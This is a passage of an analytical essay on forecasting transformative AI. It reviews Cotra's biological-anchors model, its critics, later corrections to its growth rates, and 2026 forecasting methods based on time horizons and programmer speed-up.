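In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOPs, so a training run of 10^33 FLOPs would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that.

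These assumptions give a date of about 2040 for the medium horizon. Over twenty years, the price of computing and the amount required each halve eight times, once every 2.5 years. Each falls by a factor of 256, which brings the cost down to about $150 billion. By then, spending on the largest run would have reached about $180 billion.

Her full forecast was later, because it included the more demanding anchors and a wide spread around each figure. It gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The median moved only to about 2065 when Alexander changed several inputs at once, including the weights, the share of national income a company would spend, and the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

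He was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although their computing requirements differ by up to seventeen orders of magnitude. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the anchors use the same forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending, and steady doubling turns large differences in the requirement into small differences in the date, as it did in Moravec's forecasts.

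In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier. She gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative, had come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and had been surprised by how fast AI progressed.

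### Has any machine had a human lifetime of training?

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test, since companies have now used more computing than it calls for. Epoch AI explains that Cotra counted from birth to age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

| Model | Released | Training compute in FLOPs | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 10^23 | 0.1 |
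| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 3 × 10^25 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | about 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

The Llama figure comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, and the Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI. Companies have not published figures for many of the newest models, so some 2026 training runs may well be larger.

Cotra expected that more than 10^24 FLOPs would be needed. She multiplied the anchors by factors of about 10 to 1,000 because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives her median for the lifetime anchor as 10^27 FLOPs. Grok 4's training used slightly less than that, but Cotra's estimate was for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the Grok 4 run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOPs of training with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times her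 median.

So a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough to produce a machine with the full range of human abilities, at least with the methods companies have used so far. One likely reason is that a baby's brain comes with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, while training usually starts a network from random settings. People also learn from far less text than a language model does. Better methods might reduce the requirement to 10^24, since a human brain learns with about that much computing, but nobody can work out from that number when those methods will arrive.

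The result is also only limited evidence against brain comparisons in general. Models trained with hundreds of times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime outperform most people in some fields. A forecaster who had used the lifetime anchor to predict when AI would become useful, rather than when it would match people at everything, would have done well.

### Does equal computing tell us anything?

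Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole approach of basing forecasts on the brain was wrong. He compared it to predicting AI from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. One could correctly work out when machines would use that much power, but this wouldn't help predict AI, because brains and machines turn energy into useful thought in completely different ways. He thought the same was true of computing, because the number of operations a mind needs depends on how it works, and nobody could say how the first human-level AI would work.

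He applied this to the evolution anchor as well. Natural selection keeps random changes that help, while researchers can understand a problem and go straight to a better design. The amount of computing that evolution used is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers will need. The computing needed to simulate all of evolution in enough detail might be an upper limit, but one so large that it is almost useless for choosing a date.

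Third, Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring a larger change than Cotra's forecast allowed. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computing power needed. Yudkowsky compared the change he expected to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could have built in 1900 with any reasonable amount of resources but many people could build in 1920. He also reasoned that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would look for other methods and probably find them before then. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and once offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

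The comparison with watts shows that a shared unit doesn't make two systems comparable, but it understates what computing can predict. A program is no less capable when it runs on a chip that uses half the power, whereas a language model trained with half the computing is usually worse, by an amount engineers can estimate in advance. Computing is therefore a much better guide to AI's progress than electricity is. But those estimates come from experiments on machines, and they don't show how well a language model performs when its computing equals a brain's.

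Holden Karnofsky, then a co-leader of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's forecast as a soft upper bound. Even if machines work differently from brains, he thought it reasonable to guess that people would need no more computing to produce intelligence than nature did. Yudkowsky's claim that researchers can use insight even supports this guess, because insight should reduce the computing needed for the search. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative, with some caveats.

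This defence works better for some anchors than for others. A brain's lifetime of learning has already failed as an upper bound, because it left out the work evolution had done beforehand, and training runs have used more computation without matching people. The evolution anchor includes that work and is a more convincing bound, but Karnofsky acknowledged that it gave only about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. Such a bound can persuade someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, but it is too loose to show whether that AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

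### The input that changed most

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended computing as a basis for forecasts without comparing computers with brains. He wrote that AI progress depends on computing, human research and time. Computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He argued that a forecaster should use all three but put the most effort into the one that had changed the most. More computing also helps indirectly, by making new experiments and methods possible.

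Vanessa Kosoy answered that algorithms would keep improving even if the number of researchers stayed constant, because researchers produce new ideas every year. Shulman replied that other evidence could separate the two influences, including tests of old software on new hardware and the effects of sudden changes in the supply of computing. He thought this evidence pointed to hardware as the larger influence.

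Kosoy's objection to Cotra's neural-network anchors is harder to answer. Kosoy argues that a brain-sized network trained by the methods of 2020 might not perform like a brain at all, and that future methods might need a completely different amount of computing. Shulman's argument gives a reason to watch growth in computing, but it doesn't establish how much computing is enough for machine intelligence.

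Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate calculation rested on little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for enough decades, he reasoned, even absurdly expensive ways of making AI become affordable, so the anchors hardly matter. He added that her forecast for algorithms came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs. That study found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on transformative AI than on a narrow task with a clear score. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

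### What the forecast got wrong

Events have supported nostalgebraist's aside more than his main objection. In his 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that AI would advance through ever larger training runs, and with coming close on spending and the price of computing. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Later estimates put the annual gain at 200 per cent, a tripling.

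Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, with computing growing about 2.8-fold and better algorithms supplying the rest. Alexander puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, with computing growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra therefore underestimated both inputs, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

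Alexander used these numbers to explain a change in a later forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's newer estimates into Davidson's model in 2025, which moved its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

*Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the review Alexander means, gives somewhat different figures. It puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. It gives 2040 as Davidson's original date for full economic automation, when AI could profitably do any task people did for pay in 2020, after at most a year of adapting it to the job.

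More importantly, faster growth alone does not bring the date to 2030.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computing and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Training requirement cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOPs | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios, two with slower growth later | about 2030 |

The review based its lower requirement on existing AI systems rather than on the brain. It estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOPs of effective training compute and could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had guessed that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of tasks would take a millionfold increase. From 2.5 per cent, the increase needed was about 200,000 times, which gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOPs.

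This replaces a comparison with the brain with a guess about existing machines. Keeping the original requirement and correcting only the growth rates gives late 2034. That is still a large improvement, but it weakens Alexander's claim that correcting one or two of the growth rates would have given today's date. The 2.5 per cent figure is also uncertain. The review relies on a test of research engineering and interviews with researchers, and says the share is hard to measure.

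### Right method, wrong numbers?

A simple calculation shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOPs in 2020 and assumes that this rate is constant.

| Requirement in FLOPs | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

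At the faster rate, it would take only about eleven years to reach even the amount of computing in all of evolution. A thousandfold error in the requirement changes the forecast by three years, while using the wrong growth rate for the medium horizon changes it by eight. Cotra spent much of her effort on the anchors, but the growth rate, which she examined least, affected the forecast more.

Growth can't continue at this rate indefinitely. *Takeoff speeds update* predicted that spending would become a serious constraint around 2030, when building data centres for the next generation of models and their users would cost nearly $1 trillion. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

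Alexander considers the method largely vindicated, because AI improved in step with effective compute and no new paradigm invalidated the calculation. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but attributes this to existing methods instead of a new one. Yudkowsky was still critical in December 2025, when he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been bad and had influenced which work received money.

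Cotra's approach has been only partly vindicated. It did well on how fast computing grew and whether AI kept improving, but human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the date that the corrected model gives. Researchers also can't check whether 10^33 FLOPs is the right requirement, and that requirement is the only part of the approach that comes from biology.

Alexander tries to test the anchors. He argues that AI can already do tasks that take people hours, which rules out horizons of seconds, and that few human projects need horizons of years. But METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of work needed to judge a change during training. A model can learn mostly from predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon, and then complete a task that takes a person several hours. If anything, this supports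 the short-horizon anchor. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes this less clear, because some of the training now has longer horizons.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, had identified another fault by 2022. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, such as the rate at which algorithms improve, so her result looked more certain than it was. Her forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

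The earlier, simpler forecasts don't look less accurate than hers. Moravec left out the cost of training, which made his dates earlier, and the billions that companies would spend on it, which made them later, so the two errors partly cancelled out. In about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who also compared computers with the brain's speed, both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. A more complete model isn't necessarily more accurate, but it is easier to correct because one can see which input was wrong.

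### How forecasters work in 2026

Leading forecasts now start from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the change in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, but thinks trends in test results now give better evidence of how much computing human-level AI will need. The first version of its model extended METR's time horizons to the point where AI could take over all the programming at an AI company.

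The group calls this milestone the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This is well short of human-level AI, which comes later in the group's model, after AI has also learned to choose good research directions.

Simpler forecasts extrapolate the time horizon directly. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the horizon doubles every 170 days until AI can complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time, which takes about four years. That is enough time for 8.6 doublings, which multiply the horizon by almost 400. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon must have started at about 26 minutes.

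Computing power still matters in these forecasts because the trend may depend on it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) noted that time horizons and computing had both grown at constant rates since 2019. In their model, better algorithms also come from investment in computing, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing. If companies can't keep increasing their computing as fast, time horizons will grow more slowly, and extending the straight line on METR's chart will give dates that are too early.

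By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had become less confident in time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives their programmers, and now prefers the speed-up. In its simplest version, the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate:

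months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guess was that a company would no longer need human programmers once the speed-up reached 20. His other median guesses were a speed-up of 2 in mid-2026 and a doubling time of five months, which together put that point 21 months later, in 2028.

| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Doublings needed | Months at 5 per doubling |
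|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 |

The lowest two figures are the ends of a range from a METR study. METR thought the range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. These figures all measure the same thing, but the date ranges from 2027 to 2030 depending on which one is used.

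This calculation works like Moravec's, but it uses a measured speed-up instead of a computer's speed and an estimated target instead of the brain. Its advantage is that forecasters can check their starting point and trend every few months. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. The target is still a judgment, and the trend may change before AI reaches it.

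The group's three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The group acknowledges that its members may have favoured figures that confirmed their existing views. The three measures also feed into the same model of how computing and research drive progress, so they are no more independent than Cotra's anchors were.

Opinion outside this group varies widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. In late 2025, combined forecasts from prediction sites put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%.

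Some forecasts still use comparisons with brains. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, bases its training requirement on the kind of anchor Cotra used, and its median settings give 2034 for human-level AI. Davidson also used the relation between animals' brain size and behaviour, much as Moravec used his guppies and mice. It was one of seven considerations behind Davidson's guess at how much more computing AI needs to go from doing some of people's work to doing all of it. But the AI Futures Project now doubts even that a single amount of training compute determines what a model can do, because so much also depends on how companies train and run it.
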